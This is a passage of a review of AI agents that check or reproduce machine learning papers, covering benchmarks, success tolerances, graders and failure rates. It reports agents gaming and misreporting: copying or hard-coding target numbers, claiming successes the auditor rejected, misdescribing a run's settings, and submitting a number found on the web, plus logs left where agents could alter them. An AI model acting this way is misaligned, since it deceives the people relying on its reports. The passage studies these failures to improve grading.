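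With NOVA, when the agent had to read the whole paper, it sometimes stopped early and left out metrics. In both conditions it sometimes replaced a complicated scoring procedure with a simpler one. The simpler scoring is more worrying for a checker, because it still produces a number that somebody could compare with the paper's.

Benchmarks are also an easy case, since they have fixed data and fixed scoring. Benjelloun and colleagues acknowledge that training a model involves many more choices and is harder to describe. If authors record the wrong data split in a task file, every agent that follows the file will repeat the error. Benjelloun and colleagues think that authors will adopt the format only if leading conferences require it, perhaps as part of their checklists.

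### Checks before anything runs

An agent can look for problems in a release before anyone pays for computing time. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using problems reported by real users. People who can't get a paper's code to work often report it publicly as a GitHub "issue", and *ReproRepo* collected 7,553 such issues about 1,149 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR.

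For each paper, an agent received the text and a copy of the code. If the authors had since dealt with an issue, the copy dated from just before the user reported it. The agent, which had no internet access and could not run the code, had to list the problems a user was likely to meet, starting with the most likely. A language model then compared the first ten entries with the hidden issues. An "exact" match had to identify substantially the same problem with the same trigger. A "semantic" match only had to be usefully related, for example by pointing out that model files were missing but naming the wrong ones.

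The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running the model GPT-5.5, found at least one related problem for 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers and at least one exact match for 59.7%. Of all the issues, it found something related to 58.1% and matched 25.4% exactly. A run cost $1.26 on average. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found at least one related problem for 89.0% of papers, for $0.29.

It is less clear how many of the warnings were false. Li and colleagues ran the agents on code in which the authors had already fixed a known problem, and the agents still reported that problem in at most 3.5% of cases. This shows that the agents don't simply repeat stock complaints, but not how many of the ten entries on a typical list are wrong. Li and colleagues also examined 89 top-ranked warnings that matched no user's complaint, and found concrete evidence for every one. But the study included only papers with at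 least one reported problem, about 9% of those the conferences accepted, so it can't show how the agents would treat a release that works.

The agents were best at finding incorrect or incomplete setups, such as missing model files or scripts that don't match the paper, and code that crashes immediately. They were worse at predicting crashes late in a long run and at spotting code that finishes but gives the wrong number. Wrong numbers matter most to someone deciding whether to believe a result, and usually the only way to find them is to run the code.

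*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) focuses on a narrower fault, where the code runs but does something other than what the paper describes. In one example, a paper describes multiplying the signal inside a neural network by one learned number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range 0 to 1, so the network can never multiply the signal by more than 1 or subtract anything from it. A rerun would reproduce the reported score, but the reader would credit it to the method described in the paper, which nobody had tested.

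They collected 92 real mismatches, 42 from GitHub issues and 50 from published reproduction reports, including those of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. They left out ordinary bugs and settings that a user could easily change. They also had a language model insert 543 artificial mismatches into other projects, partly to cover fields such as physics. Then they gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list the mismatches.

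The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. Models did best when the paper described a step that the code lacked, because they could look for each described step in turn. They did worst when the code contained an important step that the paper never mentioned, because they had to pick it out from the many details that no paper would include. Performance also fell as the papers and code got longer, and most models did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training.

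The 46.7% here and the 90% in *ReproRepo* measure different things. The 90% is the share of papers for which the agent found anything related to any complaint. The 46.7% is the share of individual mismatches that a model identified, which is more comparable to the 25.4% of issues that Codex matched exactly. The models in *SciCoQA* also had to answer from a single prompt, while the agents in *ReproRepo* could search through the files. Newer models working as agents might well find more.

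Most of the mismatches the models reported were real. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the predictions that matched no known mismatch, and judged 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85.7% of GPT-5's to be correct. They added the confirmed mismatches to the known ones, leaving out minor cases, which gave 129 in all. GPT-5 had found 51% of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41%. The agent audit by Iversen and colleagues had a similarly low rate of false findings, but that rate does not measure how many faults an audit has missed.

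A warning from one of these tools is worth following up, since a person can look at the lines of code in question and dismiss a false alarm. A report of no mismatches is much less useful. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed mismatches the more serious failure because they create false assurance, and by their figures a model that reports nothing may have missed about half of the mismatches present.

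## Deciding in advance what counts as a successful reproduction

Before an agent runs anything, the person commissioning the check has to choose which result to reproduce, how close the new number must be to the published one, and how to grade the attempt. If they wait until they have seen the new number, they can find a reason to call almost any result a success or a failure.

### Picking a claim and an experiment

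Most papers report many numbers, but only some bear on the main claim. For their RECLAIM benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model state each paper's central claim in one sentence and find the cheapest experiment in the paper that still supports it. They then reviewed its choices by hand. Papers tend to feature their largest model or their full set of tests, but often also report a smaller experiment that uses the same method.

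One of the 100 papers introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting models that relate images to text. Training normally involves running a model forwards to get an answer, then working backwards through it to find out how to adjust it. SharpZO needs only the forward runs, and the paper claims that it improves prompt tuning, which adapts a model by learning a short addition to its input. The pinned accuracy is 79.42% on the test images of EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten categories. The model is a version of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, and it learns from 16 labelled examples per category. The whole original experiment took 12.7 minutes on one graphics processor.

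An agent that gets 79.42% has shown that SharpZO reaches that accuracy on EuroSAT, but not that it works on other kinds of image or with larger models. It also hasn't shown that SharpZO improves on any other method, because that requires a comparison and the pin contains only one number. The agent would also have to run a rival method under the same conditions, which might double the cost of the check. That would often be worth the expense, since a reader usually cares more about whether a method beats the alternatives than about its exact score.

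A usable success criterion specifies the configuration to run, the metric, the reported value, the data on which to measure it, and whether the agent must match that value or only beat a baseline. These details must be consistent, because an agent can't honestly reproduce a large model's score with a small model's settings.

The pin should also specify whether the agent must train the model itself. In one RECLAIM task, the pinned experiment was a full training run of CQ-DINO, which finds objects in images. The trained model had been released, and the agent's instructions were to evaluate a released model if that would give the headline result. The agent did this and got an average precision of 46.3%, exactly the paper's figure. The grader still marked the paper as not reproduced, because the agent hadn't done the training. Salunkhe and colleagues had withheld the pinned configuration so that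 agents would have to work it out from the paper. This makes the test harder, but someone who only wants to know whether a paper is reliable has no reason to withhold the configuration.

Pins can also be wrong, and someone has to decide in advance how the grader should handle that. Salunkhe and colleagues told their grader in its prompt to correct a pin if the paper contradicted it, but told it in the grading rules to use the pin exactly as written. Some pins were also vague. One paper's "point estimate" begins with "negligible bias", so a grader can't determine whether a new result is within 5% of it.

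### Setting the tolerance

Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. Two runs of the same code can therefore give different scores even if nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose that repeated runs of an experiment vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that the authors and the agent each ran it once. Both results vary, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, requiring the agent's result to fall within 1 point of the published number would reject about 48% of faithful reproductions, while allowing a difference of 2 points would reject about 16%.

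More runs help because averages vary less than single results. If the authors average *m* runs and the agent averages *n*, and single runs have a standard deviation of σ, then

standard deviation of the difference = σ × √(1/*m* + 1/*n*).

With σ at 1 point, this gives:

| Authors' runs | Agent's runs | Standard deviation of the difference | Within 1 point | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
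| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 52% | 84% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.10 | 64% | 93% |
| 1 | Very many | 1.00 | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.63 | 89% | Over 99% |

If a published result comes from a single run, the agent can't fully compensate by doing more runs of its own. It is still comparing its average with a single draw, and that average will fall outside a 1-point tolerance about a third of the time. The problem is worse if the published result is the best of several runs, because it is then higher than a typical run would give.

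A wide tolerance keeps faithful runs from failing, but it also lets bad ones pass. Suppose the reproduction's true average is 3 points below that of the paper's experiment, perhaps because the released code differs from the code the authors used. A 2-point tolerance would wrongly pass this result about 24% of the time with one run on each side, and about 6% of the time with five. A 4-point tolerance would pass it 76% of the time with one run on each side and 94% of the time with five. More runs make the verdict more consistent, but if the tolerance is wider than the error that matters, they also make a wrong pass more likely.

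Salunkhe and colleagues use the original paper's stated tolerance, if there is one. Otherwise, a reproduced number must be within 5% of the reported value. SharpZO reports an accuracy of 79.42%, so any accuracy between about 75.5% and 83.4% counts as a match. The rule is simple and leaves the grader no discretion, but its strictness depends on how a paper expresses its result. If SharpZO had reported the same result as an error rate of 20.58%, the tolerance would be about 1 percentage point in either direction instead of about 4.

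The 5% rule also doesn't adjust for how much the runs vary. For TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, an agent ran five random seeds and got scores between 98.88 and 98.92, but the rule would have allowed it to miss by nearly 5 points. One of the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues used to develop the benchmark reports a score of 138.0 ± 88.1. Five per cent of 138 is about 7, so a faithful run could easily fall outside that margin.

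The tolerance can even be wider than the improvement that the paper claims. LayerNorm Scaling is a small change to how a language model processes its internal signals. The paper reported a perplexity of 25.76 with the change, compared with 26.73 for the standard model. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The five per cent tolerance ran from roughly 24.5 to 27.0, which included the standard model's published score. An agent then measured 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it. The improvement had shrunk from 0.97 to 0.14, but 24.93 was within the tolerance, and the grader marked the paper as reproduced with a note about the narrower gap. The score without the change was also within the tolerance, so on the number alone the agent could have passed without using the method.

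RECLAIM's rules partly avoid this problem by forbidding the 5% tolerance for claims that one method beats another. Of the 100 pins, 62 are values to match, 21 are baselines to beat and 14 are thresholds to reach. For a baseline pin, the agent must measure both methods, and the reproduction succeeds if the new method does better, even if only by 41% to 40%. The LayerNorm Scaling pin is a value to match, although the claim seems to be about an improvement.

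If a reproduction counts as successful whenever the new method scores higher than the old one, a single run of each is weak evidence for a small improvement. A new method that is no better than the old one will still score higher half the time. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, a method that really is 1 point better will score higher about 76% of the time with single runs and 94% of the time with the average of five runs of each.

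It makes more sense to base the tolerance on the variation between runs. If the paper reports the spread of its results over several seeds, the commissioner can use that. Otherwise, a few repeated runs will give a rough estimate. The tolerance should be wide enough to pass most faithful runs but clearly narrower than the improvement that the paper claims. If no tolerance meets both conditions, the experiment is too noisy to show whether the improvement reproduces with the planned number of runs, and it is better to find this out before paying for them.

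A near miss is hard to interpret without an estimate of the variation. In 76 of the 400 RECLAIM runs, slightly more than succeeded, the agent carried out the right procedure but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people reproduce the same papers on the same machines, so they can't tell how many of these misses came from mistakes by the agent and how many from chance or different hardware.

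### Matching a number or filling in a rubric

The simplest grader is a script that compares two numbers. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same numbers. Requiring an exact match is reasonable when the calculation involves no randomness, for example when the agent recomputes a score from saved predictions. That requirement is far too strict for most training runs, so the script needs a tolerance.

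The script also can't detect where a number came from. The target value is in the paper, so the agent always has access to it. The agent could copy the number, read it from a results file the authors released, or try different settings until one happened to match.

A rubric gives a fuller account of what the agent did. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 papers from ICML 2024 without access to the authors' code. Each paper's rubric, developed with one of its authors, breaks the task into a tree of requirements. The smallest requirements, 8,316 in all, are specific enough for an expert who knows the paper to check each one in under 15 minutes. A grader marks each of these as passed or failed. The score for each larger requirement is the average of the scores beneath it, weighted by importance rather than difficulty.

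For example, suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats the standard one and that a particular component is responsible. A small rubric might look like this:

| Branch | Requirement | Weight within branch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (weight 3) | The code implements the new method correctly | 1 | Pass |
| | Training ran for both methods | 1 | Pass |
| | The new method scored higher | 2 | Fail |
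| Test of the component (weight 1) | The code can switch the component off | 1 | Pass |
| | The score drops without it | 1 | Pass |

The main comparison gets a score of (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and the test of the component gets 1. The total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

An attempt can earn a respectable rubric score without reproducing the paper's main result. The score measures how much of the work an agent completed, which is useful for comparing agents. Someone deciding whether to believe the paper should look at the rubric items about results separately rather than rely on a high total.

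*PaperBench* has separate items for whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match. The code items alone are a poor guide to the rest. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version that grades only the code, and for the model they compared, OpenAI's o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48.

To make copying harder, Starace and colleagues run the agent's code from the start on a clean machine and grade that output, rather than results from the agent's own session. This excludes results that the agent merely saved in a file. A script that just prints the right number would still run, though. The grader doesn't see the source code when it marks the items about results, so it could catch such a script only through the items about code.

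Each rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write them well. The papers' authors also supplied clarifications that the agents could read. This makes a failed attempt easier to interpret, because a gap in the paper is less likely to be the cause. An ordinary check can't rely on that much cooperation, since nearly half the authors Raff emailed didn't answer.

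### Auditing where the number came from

RECLAIM needs much less preparation because its grader applies one general set of rules to every paper. Salunkhe and colleagues fixed these rules before grading any of the reported runs. The grader, which they call an auditor, is an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 5) that can access the files the agent left behind and run commands on them.

The auditor first finds the table or passage in the paper that contains the pinned result. Because it treats the agent's report as unverified, it looks for the command that produced each number and for signs that the command ran, such as training logs, a plausible running time and new output files. It also checks that the agent used the right data, model and settings.

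It also tries to prove the number wrong. It searches the code for the measured value, in case the agent typed it in. It checks that the prediction files have about the right number of rows, and that the results files date from the run and did not come with the authors' code. If the claim is a comparison, it examines the baseline just as closely, because an agent can make a new method look better by running the old one badly.

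The auditor can write a short script to recompute a score from saved outputs, but each command can run for at most 60 seconds. For Toto, a forecasting model, the auditor applied the authors' scoring procedure to the agent's raw predictions and got the same score as the agent.

The auditor gives each attempt a score from 0 to 10, and a fixed program converts the score into a verdict:

| Score | What the auditor found | Verdict |
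|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | The right experiment ran and met the target, with at most minor deviations | Reproduced |
| 6–7 | The right quantity has a sound origin, but it missed the target or an important deviation remains | Partial |
| 2–5 | The attempt crashed, fell well short, or relied on an unchecked substitute | Not reproduced |
| 1 | Nothing shows that the experiment ran, and the agent didn't pretend otherwise | Unverifiable |
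| 0 | The agent copied or hard-coded the number, or misrepresented what it had done | Disqualified |

The program can override the auditor's score. If the auditor reports a serious breach, such as a copied number, the program sets the score to zero. If the auditor awards 6 or more but also reports that nothing ran, the program reduces the score to 1. Of the 400 attempts, 55 received a zero and 73 passed. Of those that passed, 52 scored 8, the lowest passing mark.

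The rules on released files are especially useful for anyone writing their own. An agent may use the authors' code, data and trained models, since remaking them would often test nothing. It may not take the result from a released file, because that file would give the same number even if the paper were wrong. An agent that openly copies the result this way can score at most 4, and one that presents the number as its own measurement gets zero.

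The weak point is that the auditor depends on records the agent could have changed. The system automatically logged each command and step, but in a folder the agent could write to, and Salunkhe and colleagues did not add a check for tampering. They don't report any agent altering the logs, but anyone setting up a similar check should store them somewhere the agent can't reach, and could add *PaperBench*'s step of rerunning the finished code on a clean machine. The rerun would cost more, although the agents' scripts in *PaperBench* took only five and a half minutes on average.

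### How accurate the graders are

Both teams compared their language-model graders with people and summarised the agreement as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that the human also passed. Recall is the share of the human's passes that the grader also passed. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A grader whose judgments always match the human's has an F1 of 1. Low precision or low recall reduces the F1, so a grader can't score well by passing everything or by passing only the most obvious cases.

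Starace and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 for the grader they chose, which used OpenAI's o3-mini. RECLAIM's auditor scored 0.82, but that figure measures something different.

The *PaperBench* figure applies to single rubric items, such as whether the code uses the right setting, while the RECLAIM figure applies to the verdict on a whole attempt. An error on one item among hundreds barely changes a *PaperBench* score, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An error in RECLAIM is a wrong verdict on whether the agent reproduced the result.

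The F1 also depends on the share of cases that deserve to pass. In the *PaperBench* comparison, random guessing scores 0.49. RECLAIM's auditor passed only 73 of the 396 attempts that started. If about that many deserved to pass, grading by coin toss would score about 0.27, so RECLAIM's 0.82 would be a bigger improvement over guessing than *PaperBench*'s 0.83.

The evidence behind the two figures also differs. Starace and colleagues tested their grader on partial replications of five papers, which they made from scratch or by modifying the authors' code. These attempts were not designed to deceive, and they list tests with deliberately misleading submissions as future work. They also say their grader is less accurate than a human expert and can grade the same work differently each time. Salunkhe and colleagues used real attempts by agents, including dishonest ones, and three people divided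 the grading of all 396.

Salunkhe and colleagues don't say how many of the auditor's errors were wrong passes and how many were wrong failures. If the people passed 73 attempts, as the auditor did, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that about 60 attempts were passed by both. The auditor would have wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 13. Nearly one in five of its "reproduced" verdicts would be wrong, even though it agreed with the people on 93% of all attempts. This is a good reason to have a person check the evidence behind a pass when the paper matters.

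Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the human graders. Only one person graded each attempt, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed. The graders also used the auditor's rules and the same pinned results, so a high F1 shows that the auditor applied the rules much as a person would, but not that the rules are good. A person following them could also have passed the LayerNorm Scaling attempt.

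### What agents say about their own work

Reproduction attempts need independent grading because agents don't always report their results accurately. In RECLAIM, 359 of the attempts ended with a machine-readable verdict from the agent. The agents claimed success in 128 of these, while the auditor found 73 successes. At least 55 of the claims (43%) were therefore unsupported, and more were if the auditor's 73 include any attempts that the agent hadn't called a success.

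The agents' self-reports also erred in different directions. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes where the auditor counted 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 where the auditor counted 27. DeepSeek may have applied a stricter standard than the 5% rule. Discounting every self-report by the same amount therefore wouldn't correct the errors.

A better score than expected can be as much a sign of the wrong experiment as a worse one. In one attempt, the agent, Qwen3.6-27B, was reproducing a paper that describes a method for planning short routes through thousands of points. The pinned result was a route 3.25% longer than the best one, with an optional feature switched off. The agent got 2.86%. It noticed that a bug in the paper's script left the feature on even when the user typed "False", but it still wrote that it was running the experiment with the feature off, and reported that it had reproduced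 the result and slightly improved on it. The auditor saw that 2.86% was the paper's own figure with the feature switched on, and gave the attempt a 6, a partial result, because the agent had never measured the pinned quantity.

### Why a good write-up is not enough

It would be cheaper to have a language model review the agent's finished write-up, as a referee reviews a paper, but *MLReplicate* (2026) suggests that this works badly. The benchmark tested six systems that carry out machine learning research and write complete manuscripts about it. They produced 45 manuscripts, eight of them too short to review. An automated conference-style reviewer accepted 10 of the other 37.

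People then reviewed the manuscripts. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, 59% of the human reviews of those 10 accepted manuscripts found fabricated or unsupported claims, although the abstract of *MLReplicate* attaches the 59% to the "accepted automated reviews". Both versions give a percentage of reviews, so the figure doesn't mean that about six of the 10 manuscripts contained fabrications. Still, people often found serious problems in work that the automated reviewer had approved, and they found invented results and methodological flaws in the output of all six systems. They may have missed other problems, since *MLReplicate* did not validate the experiments behind the manuscripts.

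Other studies have found that automated reviews of write-ups are unreliable. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one in which language models gave a system's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 and people gave the same papers 3.8. In another, the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to the human originals ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which language model judged them. Anyone who uses a language model as a grader should therefore choose the model and version beforehand, use them for every paper, and give the model the code, logs and outputs as well as the report.

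## Running the agent: how often it succeeds and how it fails

Agents have reproduced results in anywhere from fewer than one in ten attempts to nearly all of them, depending on what the authors released, which model the agents used and how the testers chose the papers.

### From the paper to the report

In RECLAIM, the agent starts on a machine with Python but no machine learning libraries, and has up to 300 rounds of commands to finish.

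The agent first has to work out which of the paper's experiments produced the target value, and with which settings. It then downloads the paper's code and installs the libraries, or writes the method itself if there is no code. A careful agent tests the parts before running the full experiment. It might train for a few steps to see whether anything crashes, or check that a component it has written gives an intermediate value reported in the paper. Then it starts the main experiment on a graphics processor (GPU). Salunkhe and colleagues give each paper a fixed allowance of GPU time, which includes time when a reserved GPU sits idle while the model is reasoning. At the end, the agent compares its result with the paper's and fills in a report, which must include a single command that would produce its result again.

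### Rerunning code that works

The best-known test of reruns is CORE-Bench, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere published in 2024. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 45 tasks, each based on a paper from computer science, medicine or the social sciences. The code comes from Code Ocean, a website where authors post their code, data and software as one package. CORE-Bench's builders kept only papers whose code they could run successfully themselves.

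At the hardest of three levels, the agent gets the code, the data and the README, but no installation script and no command to run. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients had the highest median on some measurement. The builders ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range predicted from those runs.

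When CORE-Bench came out, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, reached 51% on Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's builders, announced that it was solved in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which gives two reasons for the jump.

The first was a change of scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in Princeton's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. When Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it scored 78%. Kapoor was unsure why. The newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Opus 4.1 had done almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent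 than in Claude Code.

The second reason was that the grading had been wrong on nine tasks. Some programs give exactly the same output every time, so the builders' three runs left no margin for variation, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. One paper could no longer be reproduced because its dataset was not at the web address in the code anymore. Correcting these errors raised the score to 95%.

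Nobody noticed most of these errors when agents were solving a fifth of the tasks, because few agents got far enough to encounter them. RECLAIM's agents also fail most of the time, so its pins and tolerances may contain similar errors that nobody will find until stronger agents attempt its tasks.

CORE-Bench also had faults that made agents look better than they were. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the answer, or something close to it, from a file that came with the code, without running the experiment. They also found 15 tasks with errors. They corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, which made a 39-task version, v1.1. Scores stayed high, with Claude Opus 4.6 solving all 39 tasks and several other agents missing only one. On a further 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, the 12 agents they tested scored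 between 84% and 100%.

Nadgir and colleagues call this accuracy saturation, meaning that the top agents' scores are too close together to rank them. Even an agent with a perfect score on the 39 tasks could fail sometimes, since that score is compatible with a true success rate of about 91%.

The scaffold still made a large difference in the new version. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 51% in CORE-Agent, although Opus 4.6 got its perfect score in CORE-Agent. A success rate therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold and may not hold if either changes.

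### How reruns still go wrong

Nadgir and colleagues examined 56 failures from ten combinations of model and scaffold. The agent calculated the wrong quantity in 18 of them and ran out of time in 17, usually after one failed repair led to another. It gave up without an answer in seven and couldn't install the necessary libraries in six.

Agents did much better when they repaired the authors' code than when they replaced it. They succeeded in 95% of the 269 runs where they found the cause of a problem and fixed it, but in only 68% of the 59 runs where they abandoned the code and wrote their own. The gap was about as large on the 26 papers where agents tried both approaches (96% against 68%), which makes it less likely that the gap arises because agents rewrite code mainly when the problem is hard.

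The program for one paper on classification crashed because its working folder's name was too long for the operating system. Several agents traced the crash to this limit, changed one setting and got the right result. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent instead encountered broken links to the data and an empty input folder. It searched the web for the paper's results rather than repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. If it had copied the right number, a grader that compared only the answers would have passed it.

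The agents' confidence did not help identify failures. Nadgir and colleagues ran five models repeatedly in Codex and asked each how sure it was of its answer. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Their confidence fell as they encountered more error messages, but the number of error messages was unrelated to success. In RECLAIM, by contrast, the agents mostly overclaimed.

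### A trial with people

A benchmark score also doesn't measure how much an agent helps a person check a paper, so Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised trial with 20 papers from machine learning and social science. Five people made 50 attempts between them, half with GPT-5.4 in Codex and half with no AI tools. Every paper had at least one attempt of each kind.

Attempts without the agent took about 2.1 times as long as attempts with it. The true difference was probably larger, because five of the 25 attempts without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with it did. The agent did all the work after a person started it in 19 of the 25 attempts that used one. In the other six, people mostly made small suggestions, but one agent made major errors and another spent a long time on the wrong approach before it stopped to ask.

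The agents ran into 114 obstacles and fully or partly overcame all but two, while people ran into 60 and left 11 unsolved. Many of the agents' extra obstacles were small, such as a missing program for reading PDF files.

The trial measured time, not accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues had no independently confirmed answers to check results against, so an attempt could finish quickly with a wrong result. The participants also co-authored the study and knew when they were using an agent. Someone who reproduces a paper by hand usually learns how its code and data work, which may be part of the reason for doing it.

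### When part of the code is missing

A rerun is the easiest case because the method already exists as a program. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents perform as more of the program is removed. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses four papers that participants in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge had already reproduced. The researchers identified 85 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) that the experiments needed, removed one or more at a time and asked agents to rewrite them from the paper. An agent passed if every experiment that relied on the missing code came within 5% of the original program's result.

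The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the tasks when one function was missing and 9.6% when two were missing. When five were missing, most models passed almost none.

Multiplying probabilities explains much of this fall. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of writing any one function correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting two right is 0.365 × 0.365, or 13%. Its chance of getting five right is under 1%. The observed 9.6% is a little below the prediction, possibly because removing more functions also means more experiments have to match. A full rebuild can require dozens of functions, so an agent needs either to be right nearly every time or to find its mistakes as it goes.

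Debugging fixed only some of the agents' failures. Their first attempt crashed 69% of the time. In 29% of runs the agent then got the code to run, but the code was also correct in only 19%, so about a third of the repaired programs ran but gave wrong results.

Repeated attempts helped too. GPT-4o passed 35% of the one-function tasks on a single attempt and 48% in at least one of five attempts. The extra successes are harder to use when checking a paper, because someone who repeats a run until the number matches will also accept more results that match by luck. It is safer to fix the number of attempts beforehand and report them all.

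PaperBench (Starace et al., April 2025) tested agents without giving them the authors' code. In its main comparison, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%. This is a rubric score, not the share of papers the agent reproduced.

People didn't find the task easy either. On three of the papers, Starace and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. After 48 hours of work, and counting the best of three attempts at each paper, the people scored 41.4% and o1 26.6%. The models in both benchmarks are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do much better, but errors still compound for any agent that has to write many parts correctly.

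### RECLAIM: papers as their authors left them

CORE-Bench includes only papers with working code, and PaperBench withholds the code from every agent. Salunkhe and colleagues instead gave agents whatever each paper's authors had released. They chose 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, about a third from each of three groups. "Run" papers came with code, data and weights, so an agent could often test the trained model. "Retrain" papers lacked the weights, so the agent had to train the model first. "Reimplement" papers had public data but no code, so the agent had to write it.

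Each paper came with an allowance of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, depending on how much its pinned experiment needed. Four agents tried each paper once, all in the same deliberately simple scaffold. These are the numbers of papers that the auditor judged reproduced:

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33 papers) | Reimplement (33 papers) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27 |
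| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10 |

Every agent did worst when there was no code. The effect of missing weights is much less clear. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 41% on Run papers to 27% on Retrain papers, but with so few papers the difference could be chance, and the other three agents did about as well or slightly better on Retrain papers. A released model saves the agent from training one, but the agent may test the wrong file or use the wrong settings. Agents made one of these mistakes in 18 of the 136 attempts at Run papers and nine of the 132 at Retrain papers.

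The agents differed more in how often they earned at least a partial result. On Retrain papers, Muse Spark and DeepSeek did so in about two thirds of their attempts, and MiniMax in just over a quarter. A partial result helps someone who plans to finish the reproduction by hand, but it doesn't show whether the paper's number was right.

The equal groups don't reflect the conference. Of the 687 papers whose releases Salunkhe and colleagues could fully classify, 33% belonged to Run, 44% to Retrain and 13% to Reimplement, and most of the others either had no experiments or depended on something inaccessible. If DeepSeek's rates held for all the papers in the three groups, its overall rate would be

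(0.33 × 41% + 0.44 × 27% + 0.13 × 12%) / 0.90 ≈ 30%.

The rate for a real conference would probably be lower, because the benchmark leaves out experiments that take more than 96 hours or require a paid model.

### Where the attempts failed

A language model read the record of each attempt and gave it one label for its main outcome. The counts are therefore approximate, but they show where the attempts ended:

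| Main outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right procedure, but the number was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
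| Reported a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(The auditor passed 73 attempts. One of them has the label for measuring the wrong file.)

The agent's most common error was to write its own version of a method, run it and report the result without first checking any part against a number in the paper. Papers usually contain several numbers that could serve as checks, such as the score of a standard method under the same conditions. If the agent's version of the standard method is several points off, something is wrong with the data or the scoring, and there is no point in testing the new method yet.

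Of these 63 attempts, 38 were at papers with no code, so the agent had to write the method. The other 25 were at papers whose authors had released code, but the agent still wrote at least some of the method itself. These 25 attempts resemble the failed rewrites in CORE-Bench.

The two stronger agents, DeepSeek and Muse Spark, made this mistake less often than the two weaker ones, but they were no less likely to measure the wrong released file. Muse Spark alone accounts for 15 of the 38 cases. Authors are partly responsible, because for seven papers the released settings differed from those in the paper. An agent that uses those released settings runs a different experiment from the published one.

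Installation problems depended on the machine as well as the agent. MiniMax had 11 of the 24 installation failures. Most of its failures on Run papers came from software packages with no ready-made version for the cluster's type of processor. DeepSeek also found some of these packages missing. For one paper, it built the missing package from source. When the paper's scoring program then ran out of memory, DeepSeek wrote a replacement and checked it against the original. For another paper, it wrote its own version of the missing package but didn't check it, and the auditor disqualified the attempt.

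The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. The share was lowest for the 12 papers with a 96-hour allowance, where 48 attempts used 6% of the time available and produced one success. Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that computing time doesn't limit the agents, and suggest that papers whose experiments need a lot of computing are also more complicated to reproduce.

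The agents stopped early, and some might have succeeded if they had kept going, so these figures don't show that a smaller allowance would do just as well. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a similar pattern in MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs. In that test, 97.4% of runs finished before using half their text allowance. A person commissioning a check could require the agent, before it stops, to explain what else it could try.

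### What the successful attempts had in common

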